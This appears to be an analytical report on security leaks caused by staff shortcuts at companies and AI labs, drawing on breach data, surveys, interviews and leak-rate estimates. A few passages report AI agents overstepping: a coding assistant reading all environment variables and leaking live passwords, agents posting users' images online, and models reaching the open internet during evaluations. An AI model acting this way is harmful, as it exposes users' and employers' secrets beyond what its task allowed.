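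Monitoring software on work computers can detect some leaks that public scans miss. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, includes data from programs that watch for confidential files leaving a company. Among 858,440 cases in which staff sent material to unapproved AI tools, source code was the most common type. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of cases, or about 27,000. Verizon also found that 67 percent of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. It doesn't report how many uploads the software blocked or how sensitive the documents were.

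### Errors, misuse and outside attacks

The main part of Verizon's study covers 22,624 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly 100 contributors supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The study defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure".

Outsiders were responsible for 88 percent of the breaches and insiders for 12 percent. The study separately sorts breaches by what happened. Errors, which it defines as things done or left undone "incorrectly or inadvertently", caused 1,750 breaches, or about 8 percent. Misuse, in which insiders use their access in ways the employer did not intend, caused 766, or about 3 percent. (The study's text gives slightly higher shares, "nearly 9%" and "just under 4%", which do not match its own counts.)

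Convenience was the most common motive for misuse in Verizon's data, at 60 percent, followed by financial gain at 33 percent and espionage at 4 percent. The study's example of a convenience breach is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home, much as Pho took NSA files home.

If convenience was the motive in 60 percent of all 766 misuse cases, it caused about 460 breaches. That puts convenience leaks in the narrow sense at roughly 2 percent of all breaches. Adding the errors brings the share in the broad sense to about 10 percent, excluding informal sharing, which the study doesn't count separately. The 2 percent estimate is uncertain because Verizon doesn't report how many cases had a known motive. It knew the offender's type of job in only 89 misuse cases, so the motives may come from a similarly small group.

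Both estimates also leave out shortcuts that made an outside attack possible, since those breaches are likely to be recorded as the work of outsiders. Attackers used stolen credentials in 36 percent of breaches, and Verizon notes that in simple attacks on websites it often doesn't know how they got them. Some may have come from careless uploads, but others came from phishing, malicious software or earlier breaches. Verizon also found a "human element" in 62 percent of breaches, but that figure includes cases where staff were tricked, so it is far too broad to measure shortcuts taken for convenience.

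Errors fell from 25 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition to 8 percent in the 2026 edition, and misuse fell from 8 percent to 3 percent. Over the same period, Verizon gained new contributors and began collecting cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns. The added extortion cases lower the share due to error even if the number of errors stays the same, so the drop does not show that staff have become more careful.

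The study has no separate category for AI companies. Insiders caused 11 percent of breaches in its information sector, which includes software publishers, but only 3 percent in professional services, which includes research firms. A lab could fit in either sector.

### Who has to report a breach

Human error caused about 32 percent of the data breaches reported to Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, in 2025, four times the share of errors in Verizon's data. The OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications for the year and attributes 716 to malicious or criminal activity. Human error caused 193 in the first half of the year, according to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*, and 194 in the second half, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*.

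The share is higher still among public bodies in the state of New South Wales. IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) covers 87 notifications from the second half of 2025. Human error was a cause in 87 percent of them, though some had more than one cause.

| Record | Breaches | Human error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 | 22,624 | 8% | 88% by outsiders |
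| Australia, 2025 | 1,205 | About 32% | 59% malicious or criminal |
| New South Wales public bodies, July to December 2025 | 87 | 87% | 24% malicious or criminal |

The share of reported breaches due to error depends heavily on who has to report and what they have to report. New South Wales law requires public bodies to report breaches, including mundane ones such as an email to the wrong person. A private company with no such duty may never tell anyone about that email, whereas a criminal gang may announce an extortion attack itself. Staff in New South Wales are therefore not necessarily ten times as careless as staff elsewhere.

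These laws protect personal data, and a company that accidentally reveals a research method usually has no similar duty to tell a regulator. In Verizon's data, 98 percent of breaches caused by error involved personal data, while only 16 percent involved internal material such as emails, plans and reports. The 8 percent figure therefore mostly reflects mistakes with personal records and is weak evidence of how often staff accidentally leak trade secrets.

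## Surveys and diaries on how often staff break the rules

Most shortcuts do no harm, so they never appear in breach records. A scan can find a leaked key but can't show why someone left it there. Researchers can learn about harmless shortcuts and people's motives by asking staff directly, as long as staff answer honestly and know when they have broken a rule.

### A two-week diary of remote workers

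The closest evidence on how often people break security rules for convenience, and how often out of ill will, comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees from a wide range of industries to report each day, for ten workdays, how stressed they were and whether they had followed their employer's security policies. A diary should be more accurate than a single questionnaire because people remember what they did today better than what they did last year.

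Over the two weeks, 67 percent of participants failed to follow the policies fully at least once. On average, they broke a rule in one of every 20 job tasks. The main reasons they gave were doing their own job better, getting something they needed and helping colleagues. Together these explained 85 percent of the cases in which people knowingly broke a rule, while a desire to cause harm explained 3 percent. About 18 percent of violations were attempts to help a coworker.

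Much of the rule-breaking was probably concentrated among certain people or on certain days. If each person had done five tasks a day, or 50 in all, with the same 1-in-20 chance of breaking a rule each time, about 92 percent of participants (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) would have broken a rule at least once, but only 67 percent did. Posey and Shoss found substantially more violations on days when people felt more stress. An earlier study of daily compliance, which the University of Delaware described in *Cranky employees more likely to violate cybersecurity policies* (2018), linked violations to bad moods.

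Participants may have hidden some malicious violations, even in a confidential diary. But if they had concealed nine out of every ten, violations committed for convenience would still have outnumbered malicious ones by almost three to one.

A bigger problem is that the ratio compares broken rules, not leaks. Someone who means harm picks out valuable files, while someone in a hurry exposes whatever is at hand, usually when nobody is looking for it. If a malicious violation were 28 times as likely to leak a secret as a non-malicious one, both kinds would leak the same number of secrets. The malice category was also narrow. An employee who sold files for money might not have wished to harm anyone, and could have chosen "to get something I needed". In Verizon's records of misuse that ended in a breach, convenience was a more common motive than financial gain, but by less than two to one.

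The diary also misses accidental mistakes, because people can't report the ones they never noticed. The 28-to-1 ratio therefore compares workarounds with malicious acts and leaves out mistakes such as Anthropic's faulty software release.

### Unapproved software at a Dutch firm

In *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied which tools people use instead of the official ones. They studied the Dutch branch of a large professional services company, which has more than 5,000 employees and handles clients' confidential data every day. In April and May 2023 they invited 2,000 people to take a survey and got 450 usable responses. They then interviewed 32 employees.

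The table gives the share of respondents who used software from outside the firm's official range, by type and purpose.

| Type of software | Client projects | General work tasks | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs they installed themselves | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Outside cloud services | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| Tools they built, such as spreadsheets | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Twenty-four percent also used a private device or personal email account, for example to forward messages home or merge their work and private calendars.

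The 64 percent figure may include staff who did not know they were breaking a rule. Company policy forbade outside tools for business tasks, but staff could install a program on their work laptops by typing in a reason, and some may have taken that as permission. Only 15 of the 32 interviewees were familiar with the policy, and only six could define shadow IT. Four said a client's project had required the tool. Much of the software was harmless in itself, including screen-capture programs and well-known video-conferencing apps.

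Staff in every department and at every rank used shadow IT, with few clear differences between groups. Management used more outside conferencing tools than other departments, and support staff used fewer. Senior managers used more of them than junior staff. Van Acken and colleagues attribute these differences to how much contact each group has with clients. That explanation fits the trouble the State Department and the Pentagon had reaching outsiders through official systems. The use of private devices and home-made tools did not differ significantly between groups. The study provides little evidence about technical staff, because only about eight respondents worked in IT and none of them gave an interview.

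The most common motive, mentioned by ten interviewees, was a missing function. Eight cited habit, and five described getting around an obstacle, for example by switching to a phone when the work laptop blocked a website. The firm had a procedure for approving new tools, but staff rarely used it. One employee said "I don't even know who IT is" and feared that a refusal would make a client's job impossible.

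Most interviewees understood the risks of shadow IT. Twenty-three of the 32 named data leaks, and 14 named malicious software. Van Acken and colleagues identified ten attitudes behind people's choices, four cautious and six risk-taking, and found that individuals held a mixture. For instance, 17 people wanted to avoid bad consequences, but six assumed that the firm's systems would raise an alarm if a program were unsafe. Five trusted a tool because their team had used it for years without trouble, and five were willing to bend rules to meet a deadline.

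Two interviewees realised while talking that they were probably breaking the rules. Another suddenly understood why the interview was anonymous: "I think you will really get punished for this kind of stuff." People who fear punishment may underreport what they do or not volunteer at all. Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey.

### Company information in public AI tools

The Dutch survey took place only months after ChatGPT appeared, so newer studies are a better guide to unapproved AI use. The largest university study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed.

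In this University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 48 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. About a third had done so at least "sometimes". The 48 percent is roughly 35 percent of all employees surveyed, since 27 percent never used AI at work. Many may not have known the rules, as 56 percent had used AI tools at work without knowing whether this was allowed.

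Among people who use AI, improper uploads were most common where the employer had banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 56 percent under a policy that guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. But these figures leave out employees who obey a ban, and most people who use AI under a ban are already breaking a rule. Companies with more sensitive data may also be quicker to impose a ban. The comparison shows that bans don't stop everyone, but not whether they reduce how much information staff upload overall.

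*Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults in five countries, gives a lower figure. Of those who used AI at work, 32 percent said they had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. The alliance is a nonprofit, but it runs the survey with CybSafe, a company that sells software for managing human error.

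The earlier figures in the same series were 38 percent in CybSafe's *Almost 40% of workers share sensitive information with AI tools* (2024) and 43 percent in CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26* (2025). The fall to 32 percent is weak evidence that staff have become more careful. The 2025 question was whether people had "ever" shared such information, and anyone who had done so by then had still done so a year later. The countries surveyed also changed between editions, and new AI users have had less time to share anything.

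Polls that recruit people at random give a firmer figure for personal accounts. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a survey of 2,021 American adults from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Half of those who used AI for work relied entirely on free access or personal subscriptions, while a third used a service from their employer (Ipsos, 2026). Some employers must have allowed free or personal access, so the first figure is not a rate of rule-breaking, but it fits Verizon's monitoring data, in which non-company accounts were also common.

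### Why people hide it

Staff often conceal their use of AI. In its review of earlier surveys, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 61 percent of employees in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing their use of AI. It also cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52 percent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

Much of this secrecy has little to do with security. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* covers a poll of more than 1,500 British workers, a third of whom did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI. About one in four thought coworkers would doubt their ability if they admitted it. If an employee secretly drafts a report with the company's approved chatbot, no information leaves the company. Secrecy becomes a security problem when it hides the use of an unapproved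 tool, because nobody can then check what staff entered into it.

### What vendors count as unapproved

Companies with something to sell publish many of the other surveys, and their estimates range from a third of workers to three-quarters. Much of the spread comes from the questions:

- HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026) reports that up to one-third of 6,000 employees in a Lenovo survey used AI without oversight from the IT department.
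- In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52 percent of employees admitted using AI tools without approval.
- PagerDuty asked people who had used AI for work whether they had used tools they believed company policy did not allow, and 66 percent said yes.
- In a survey by the career site Resume Now, 76 percent of 1,020 employees used AI tools that they had found for themselves, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026).

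PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring workarounds, because PagerDuty asked what people believed about the rules. People who use a tool they found for themselves, by contrast, may not be breaking any rule. Even "unapproved" can be ambiguous. In a Cybernews survey summarised by MarketingProfs, 59 percent of 1,003 employed Americans used AI tools that their employer had not approved, but 57 percent said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Like the staff of the Defense Digital Service, those workers had a boss's support for something the wider organisation had not agreed to.

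The information people share varies just as much. PagerDuty found that 88 percent of office professionals had shared work-related information with public AI tools, which could include routine emails. Okta asked specifically about confidential company documents and found that 39 percent of employees who used unapproved tools had shared some, or about 20 percent of all employees surveyed.

Vendors also tend to survey people who use AI heavily. In a survey by the security firm BlackFog, 86 percent of 2,000 British and American employees used AI for work at least weekly (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). When Epoch AI (2026) polled a random sample of employed Americans that July, 469 of 1,103, or about 43 percent, had used it for work in the past week. In a Statistics Canada survey, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from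 17 percent in September 2024 to 30 percent in July 2025. A vendor's percentage may therefore be reasonable for heavy users but far too high for the whole workforce.

Other headline figures give the share of companies rather than workers. Fortune (2025) reported a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks. This shows that the habit is widespread across companies, but a company can count toward the 90 percent even if few of its staff do it.

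Loose definitions and samples of enthusiastic users inflate these estimates, while embarrassment and fear of punishment lead people to underreport. Gillespie and her colleagues warn that even their anonymous survey may understate improper use. Judging by the less commercial evidence, between a third and a half of people who use AI at work have put company information into a tool they should not have used for it. None of these surveys measures how often an outsider then obtained the information.

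### A coding agent that exposed passwords

Software agents can now expose a credential while doing an employee's routine work, even when the employee hasn't chosen to take a shortcut. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, described an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during an ordinary code review. It then read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. These variables are named settings that programs look up as they run, and they often include credentials so that programs can log in automatically.

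The exposed credentials included passwords for live production systems and tokens for human-resources systems. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen attributed the repetition to agents' lack of lasting memory, so earlier warnings had no effect. TechRadar filed the story under a product made by the security company NordLayer, so the case may have come from a vendor with an interest in publicising it.

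A developer could review the files in the commits written with Claude Code before publishing them, but in this case the assistant exposed the passwords while it was still gathering information. The text an agent reads normally goes to the company running the model, so a password may leave the computer before anyone sees it on the screen. If the employee was allowed to use the assistant, the leak was closest to a slip, although the assistant got past an obstacle much as a person does in a workaround.

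Frontier labs have the same problem with their own agents. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents posted more than 50 ChatGPT users' images online. Those images belonged to customers, but an agent with access to research files could expose those files through a similar mistake. Surveys of staff will miss many such events, because employees can't report what an agent did without their knowledge.

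### How staff at AI labs might differ

No public survey appears to have asked staff at frontier labs how often they break security rules. Some of the closest evidence comes from interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025). Eight of them worked at companies that prohibited generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on a personal laptop instead of company devices. They had an unusually strong reason to use the tools, which helped them keep up with sighted colleagues. The group is too small to give a rate, but the interviews show that skilled people who depend on a tool can move it somewhere their employer can't see.

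Lab researchers have the skill to get around the rules, and their deadlines give them a reason to. They are also among the heaviest users of AI. The security company Akamai found in its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) that the heaviest users are more likely than others to share business information and upload files. If that pattern holds at the labs, their staff could create more exposures per person than the office workers in most surveys.

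On the other hand, labs give their staff excellent tools. The most common reason for shadow IT at the Dutch firm was a missing function, and a lab engineer can often build what is missing. Unlike Samsung's engineers, lab staff also have a chatbot that their own employer runs. They probably also understand the risks better than most people, but knowledge seems to protect less well than good tools. Outside software was common at the Dutch firm even though most interviewees could name data leaks as a danger.

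Good in-house AI should make lab staff less likely than other workers to upload secrets to an outside chatbot. But it doesn't stop them from talking about their research with friends, which the surveys of AI use don't cover.

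## Estimating how often lab secrets escape this way

No public source counts the leaks at frontier labs, so any estimate has to draw on known cases, scans and surveys. These cover files and credentials fairly well but hardly cover conversation. The estimates here therefore count only files and credentials exposed through convenience in the broad sense, which includes slips.

### Why known cases undercount

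A leak becomes a public case only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. A lab can quietly fix a mistake it finds itself, and even a company that responds to an outsider's warning may not want publicity. Wiz did not have permission to name the company whose leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models.

Research on cyberattacks gives some idea of how large the gap might be. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to collect the incident reports that British operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, had to file in 2024. Thirty of the reports concerned cybersecurity, and five of those came from one breach at a supplier. Over roughly the same period, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant. The centre also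 deals with organisations outside the reporting rules, so the difference does not necessarily mean that operators hid incidents.

Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of cyber incidents become public. That estimate comes from comparing public records with insurance claims. The gap between the two was much smaller for large companies than for small ones, so the public probably hears about more than 3 percent of the accidents at a famous lab. But nobody files an insurance claim when a research method slips out in conversation, so the estimate doesn't count those leaks.

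### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Tassi, le Meur and colleagues, 2023) describes how epidemiologists adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate patient numbers from overlapping databases.

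Suppose one list has 12 leaks, a second has 10, and 4 are on both. The first list includes 4 of the 10 leaks on the second, or 40 percent. If it includes the same share of all leaks, its 12 entries are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two lists contain 18 different leaks between them, which leaves 12 that are on neither.

Real lists of attacks overlap little. In *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, Hajizada and Moore checked a sample of 1,300 US public companies for the years 2017 to 2022. The companies disclosed 20 attacks in their annual filings. A volunteer-run list of attacks in the news had 11, of which 5 were also in the filings. The formula gives 20 × 11 / 5 = 44 attacks, compared with 26 that appeared in at least one source.

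Numbers this small give only a rough answer. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula adjusted for small samples. For the invented lists, that version gives (13 × 11 / 5) − 1, or about 28 leaks, with a 95 percent interval that extends up to about 41.

The method also requires that the lists be independent. If being on one list makes an event more likely to be on the other, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, gives the example of a doctor who examines a body and probably hears from the authorities that the person died at work, so the doctor's certificate is not independent of the authorities' records.

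Lists of lab leaks have the same problem, because the press learns of many cases from security researchers. GitGuardian noticed Philippe Caturegli's post about the first xAI key, and KrebsOnSecurity then reported the leak using information from both. If reporters learned of most of their cases from researchers, the overlap in the example might be 8 instead of 4. The formula would then give 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, half the correct total. If they learned of all 10 that way, it would give 12, which would imply that the researchers had missed no leaks.

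Capture-recapture also assumes that every leak has the same chance of appearing on a given list. A key on GitHub has a fair chance of appearing on both lists, but a method explained to a friend will almost never appear on either. With a third list, analysts could correct for some of the links between sources, but they still couldn't count leaks that never appear on any list.

### A range for one lab

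Since the start of 2025, staff shortcuts have led to five well-documented exposures across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, with three at Anthropic and two at xAI. Four labs over 23 months make about 7.7 lab-years, so the known rate is 0.65 exposures per lab per year. The true rate is at least that high, and research on cyberattacks suggests how far to raise the estimate. In Hajizada and Moore's sample, the news list included a quarter of the attacks that companies had disclosed, which would multiply the rate by four. If only 3 percent of incidents become public, the multiplier is about 33.

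Wiz's scan gives a second estimate that does not rely on the press. It found a working credential at 65 percent of the companies and none at the other 35 percent. If leaks happen at random and all the companies are alike, this implies an average of 1.05 working leaked credentials per company, because e<sup>−1.05</sup> is 0.35. If some companies leak much more than others, the average is higher. Dividing the average by the number of years a leaked credential keeps working gives the number of new leaks per company per year. The first xAI key worked for at least 59 days after its alert, but most of the credentials GitGuardian retested still worked after three years.

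| Evidence | Calculation | Exposures per lab per year |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases, if none are missing | 5 / 7.7 | 0.65 |
| Known cases, if the press reports a quarter | 0.65 × 4 | 2.6 |
| Known cases, if 3 percent become public | 0.65 / 0.03 | 22 |
| Scan, if a leaked credential works for three years | 1.05 / 3 | 0.35 |
| Scan, if a leaked credential works for 59 days | 1.05 / 0.16 | 6.5 |

The two methods agree on a range of roughly 0.7 to 6.5 exposures a year, so a few a year is a reasonable guess for one lab. Twenty would not be very surprising, since the scan counted only credentials on GitHub. Most of the companies that Wiz scanned are smaller than a frontier lab, which has more people who can leak a key but may also manage keys better.

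Surveys suggest far more opportunities for a leak. In the diary study of remote workers, people broke a security rule in one of every 20 tasks. At that rate, 3,000 lab employees doing five tasks a day for 230 working days a year would break about 170,000 rules a year. If there were three exposures a year, only about one violation in 57,000 would have exposed anything. Either nearly all rule-breaking is harmless, or most of its consequences go unseen, and the evidence can't show which.

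Convenience caused seven of the nine well-documented leaks at AI companies, but only about 10 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Both shares depend heavily on who collected the cases, so neither is a good estimate for a lab.

### The rate per head

A rate per employee makes it easier to see what the uncertainty means for a lab of a given size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has 3,000 staff and averages one serious exposure per 1,000 staff-years. It should expect three a year. If exposures happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 95 percent.

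If the rate is ten times lower, the lab should expect 0.3 serious exposures a year, with a 26 percent chance of at least one in a year and a 78 percent chance over five years. If the rate is ten times higher, it should expect 30 a year, and a year without any is practically impossible. A serious exposure within a few years is therefore likely across this hundredfold range, but if the rate is low, a lab can learn little from a single year without one.

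The estimate of a few exposures a year, based on cases and scans, includes minor ones, so serious exposures are probably less frequent than the middle figure here suggests. Exposures may also come in clusters, because one faulty release process can cause several, as may have happened with Claude Code. A lab with the same average would then have more years with few or no exposures and more years with many.

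### Which secrets escape

The frequency differs so much between kinds of secret that a single rate hides most of what a lab would want to know.

| Kind of secret | How often it escapes | Main evidence | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Often | Scans, two xAI keys | The lab can cancel them |
| Plans | Often | Website drafts, contractors' documents | They lose value once announced |
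| Source code | Sometimes | Two Claude Code leaks | It goes out of date as the product changes |
| Model weights | Rarely | No known case at a leading closed lab | Little, once someone has a copy |
| Methods told aloud | Unknown | Testimony and disputes | The listener needs chips and skill to use them |

Estimates of how often plans leak rest on fewer cases than estimates for credentials, because nobody can scan the internet for plans. Leaked plans can still help a rival. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's exposed draft described its new model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, which gave competitors information about cost and timing.

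Informal sharing is hard to count even when it becomes public. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed could count as several leaks or none, depending on which side one believes.

No public case appears to show a lab losing the weights of a leading closed model through a shortcut or a slip. Outsiders deliberately published the weights of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's "miqu". Mistral's chief executive said the company had distributed the old model behind miqu "quite openly", according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2, and the leaked copy carried a watermark. Miqu still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, The Decoder reported.

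The token that Wiz found comes closer to an accidental loss of weights, since its owner probably did not intend to share the private models. But Wiz did not report that anyone else had used the token, and the affected company may not be a frontier lab.

"Rarely" is therefore a judgement based mostly on the absence of known cases. Weights are too large to paste into a message by mistake, but one careless link exposed 38 terabytes of data at Microsoft, enough to hold many copies of a trillion-weight model. A thief who wanted to use stolen weights would also have no reason to post them publicly, so the public might not learn of the theft.

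### Is convenience underrated?

People who think staff shortcuts are an underrated source of leaks can point to how often these shortcuts expose information. They can also point to attacks that were recorded as the work of outsiders but may have begun with a careless upload.

Thefts can do more total damage than exposures even if they are much rarer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab has three exposures a year and one successful theft every ten years. Exposures are then 30 times as common, but thefts do more total damage if the average theft is more than 30 times as harmful as the average exposure. That is easy to imagine when many exposures involve draft web pages and a theft could involve the weights of a leading model.

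A thief can also choose what to take. The US Department of Justice alleges that the recorder at OpenAI was in an executive conference room, where someone looking for valuable secrets would put it. A capable intruder also may not need help from a careless employee. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers at the security start-up Hacktron took less than 72 hours to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its internal code repository, where they stopped.

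Known cases also miss the most successful spies. If nobody at OpenAI had looked behind the television, the recorder case would not be counted. An open folder stays visible to anyone who searches for it, so comparing known espionage cases with known file exposures is biased towards blaming staff shortcuts. Loose talk also goes unrecorded, which biases the comparison the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

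The share of espionage in official records depends heavily on the source. Ali and Hicks reviewed 14 real attacks described in advisories that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published or shared in 2024, and 5 of them, or 36 percent, were espionage. All five attacks on English healthcare that met Britain's reporting threshold that year were ransomware. The British rules cover incidents that disrupt a service, and a spy who quietly copies files doesn't disrupt one. CISA chooses which attacks to publicise, so the share of espionage in its advisories may be too high.

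Whether this risk is underrated also depends on how much attention it gets. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to one person cited by AsiaOne, but outsiders can't tell how much of that work concerns staff shortcuts. The evidence supports the view that people underrate how often shortcuts expose credentials and plans, but it does not show that shortcuts do more harm than espionage.

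### What labs would have to publish

A total number of incidents is useless unless it is clear what counts as an incident and how many were serious. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that top AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but those concerned AI systems rather than leaks by staff.

Estimating a rate would require labs to publish how many exposures they found, including those they caught themselves, and how many staff and software releases they had in the same period. For each exposure, they would need to give the kind of secret, how it got out, how long it stayed exposed and whether logs show that anyone took it. They would also have to count confirmed and suspected thefts on the same basis, because otherwise a lab could report every accidental exposure and omit the thefts.

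Anthropic has already published similar figures about its models. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The figures show both how many events the company found and how much it searched. Staff behaviour is harder to search because much of it happens outside the company's systems.

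Britain's experience suggests that the definition of an incident and its cause need particular care. The health department could not tell Ali and Hicks how the ransomware attackers had got in, because it did not hold that information. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would widen the definition of an incident from events that did harm to events "capable of" doing so. Under a definition like that, an open folder would count even if nobody had visited it.

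Labs could also measure how much their monitoring misses by planting harmless dummy keys in the kinds of places where staff leave real ones. If the monitoring finds 20 of 50 dummy keys, it catches about 40 percent, so if it also finds 12 real keys, there are probably about 30 in total. This is capture-recapture again, but the lab creates one of the lists itself, so press coverage can't link the two lists. A lab that plants its dummy keys where its scanners already look will underestimate how much it misses.

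## Why staff work around the rules

People who break security rules mostly want to get their work done, as the diary study of remote workers found. But that doesn't explain why the same person follows one rule and skips another. Researchers have studied this by interviewing staff and watching them work.

### A limited budget of effort

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies (*The Compliance Budget*, 2008). The main factors were a rule's drawbacks and benefits for the employee, and the drawbacks and benefits the employee thought it had for the company. Every rule takes some effort to follow, and Beautement and colleagues argue that people will put up with only so much before they start skipping rules. A company should therefore, they argue, treat this tolerance as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters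 most.

Suppose a researcher at a lab will accept 35 minutes of security work a day. With invented figures, her day might go like this:

| Time | Task | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Eight logins to different systems | 12 | 12 |
| 11:00 | Request for access to another team's data | 10 | 22 |
| 14:00 | Four more logins after sessions time out | 6 | 28 |
| 17:00 | Approved transfer of a file to an outside evaluator | 15 | 43 |

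The approved transfer would take her over her limit, and a link from her personal cloud account takes one minute, so she sends the link. She has broken only one rule that day, but it is the one that most directly keeps research inside the company.

If the lab cut her twelve logins to four, they would take 6 minutes instead of 18, and her security work for the day would total 31 minutes. She could then use the approved transfer system and stay within her limit, even though the lab had not changed that system.

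This assumes that one limit covers all the rules. People may instead judge each rule separately. If so, she would have sent the link even after an easy morning, and only a faster transfer system would help. Seventeen interviews aren't enough to tell which is true. The remote workers in the diary study broke more rules on stressful days, which fits a shared limit, but stress could also make each rule feel harder without one.

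### What 118 employees did instead

The interviews that gave rise to the term "shadow security" show what people do when a rule costs them too much. Kirlappos and colleagues spoke to staff in Britain and the United States, none of them senior managers, for about 50 minutes each. Forty-seven of the 118 said that following security procedures slowed their main work, and 53 said that a security measure had blocked it. Their workarounds included these:

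| Obstacle | What staff did | Number who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unreliable remote connection | Kept working copies of files on their laptops | 12 |
| Long waits for access to a system | Logged in as a colleague | 13 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down | 37 |
| Filters and restrictions that blocked work | Found unofficial routes, such as asking a sender to disguise the file type | 43 |

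One new team member used other people's logins while he waited about four months for his own access, which he got when he was about to leave. Another employee carried two company laptops because security restrictions prevented him from doing all his work on one. He was following the rules, but Kirlappos and colleagues thought someone in his position might eventually travel with only the less restricted machine and do everything on it.

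Most of the 118 also tried to protect information in their own way. One person copied files to an unencrypted memory stick but deleted them afterwards. Another worked on local copies but moved them back to the network at the end of the day. People who wrote down passwords took some care over where they kept the list. In one team, if someone left a screen unlocked, teammates might turn the display upside down and swap the mouse buttons.

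Staff devised these protections against the risks they understood, and they sometimes misjudged those risks. For example, software can often recover a deleted file from a memory stick, so the person who deleted the copy may have felt safer than he was.

Many employees learned from their own team what counted as safe. Sixty-two said the company communicated too little, and 57 said they had worked out what security messages meant with their manager or colleagues. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight people said nobody seemed to act on the problems they reported. One had objected when the company gave a contractor a laptop that still held a director's files.

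The interviewees volunteered in response to an invitation to all staff in the company's newsletter. The researchers scheduled the first 120 who replied and paid each the equivalent of $40. Volunteers may care about security more than their colleagues do, or resent it more, so these proportions may not hold for the whole company. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to confess, so more of the 118 probably used each workaround than mentioned it. Nobody checked whether any information had leaked, so the study can't show whether a written-down password was more dangerous than a borrowed login, or whether either did any harm.

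### A second organisation

*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) reports on interviews at a different organisation, where staff had devised further workarounds and protections. It argues that a company should use these to find where its rules fail, and adopt the better ones officially.

The research at both organisations grew into a doctoral thesis by Kirlappos (2016), based on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses. The thesis adds a social cause, which is that staff tend to put trust between colleagues ahead of security when the two conflict. Refusing to lend a colleague a password can look like an accusation, and the person refusing has to keep working with that colleague. The same pressure probably applies to conversation. A researcher who declines to discuss a result with a friend at another lab risks seeming cold or self-important, while the employer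 gets the benefit of the silence.

The evidence from the second organisation makes it less likely that the first was unusual. But both were large, and their managers were willing to let researchers in, so they may differ from companies that are more secretive or more complacent. *Beyond the office walls* (Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub, 2024) has since extended the idea to people who work remotely.

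### Passwords taped to machines in hospitals

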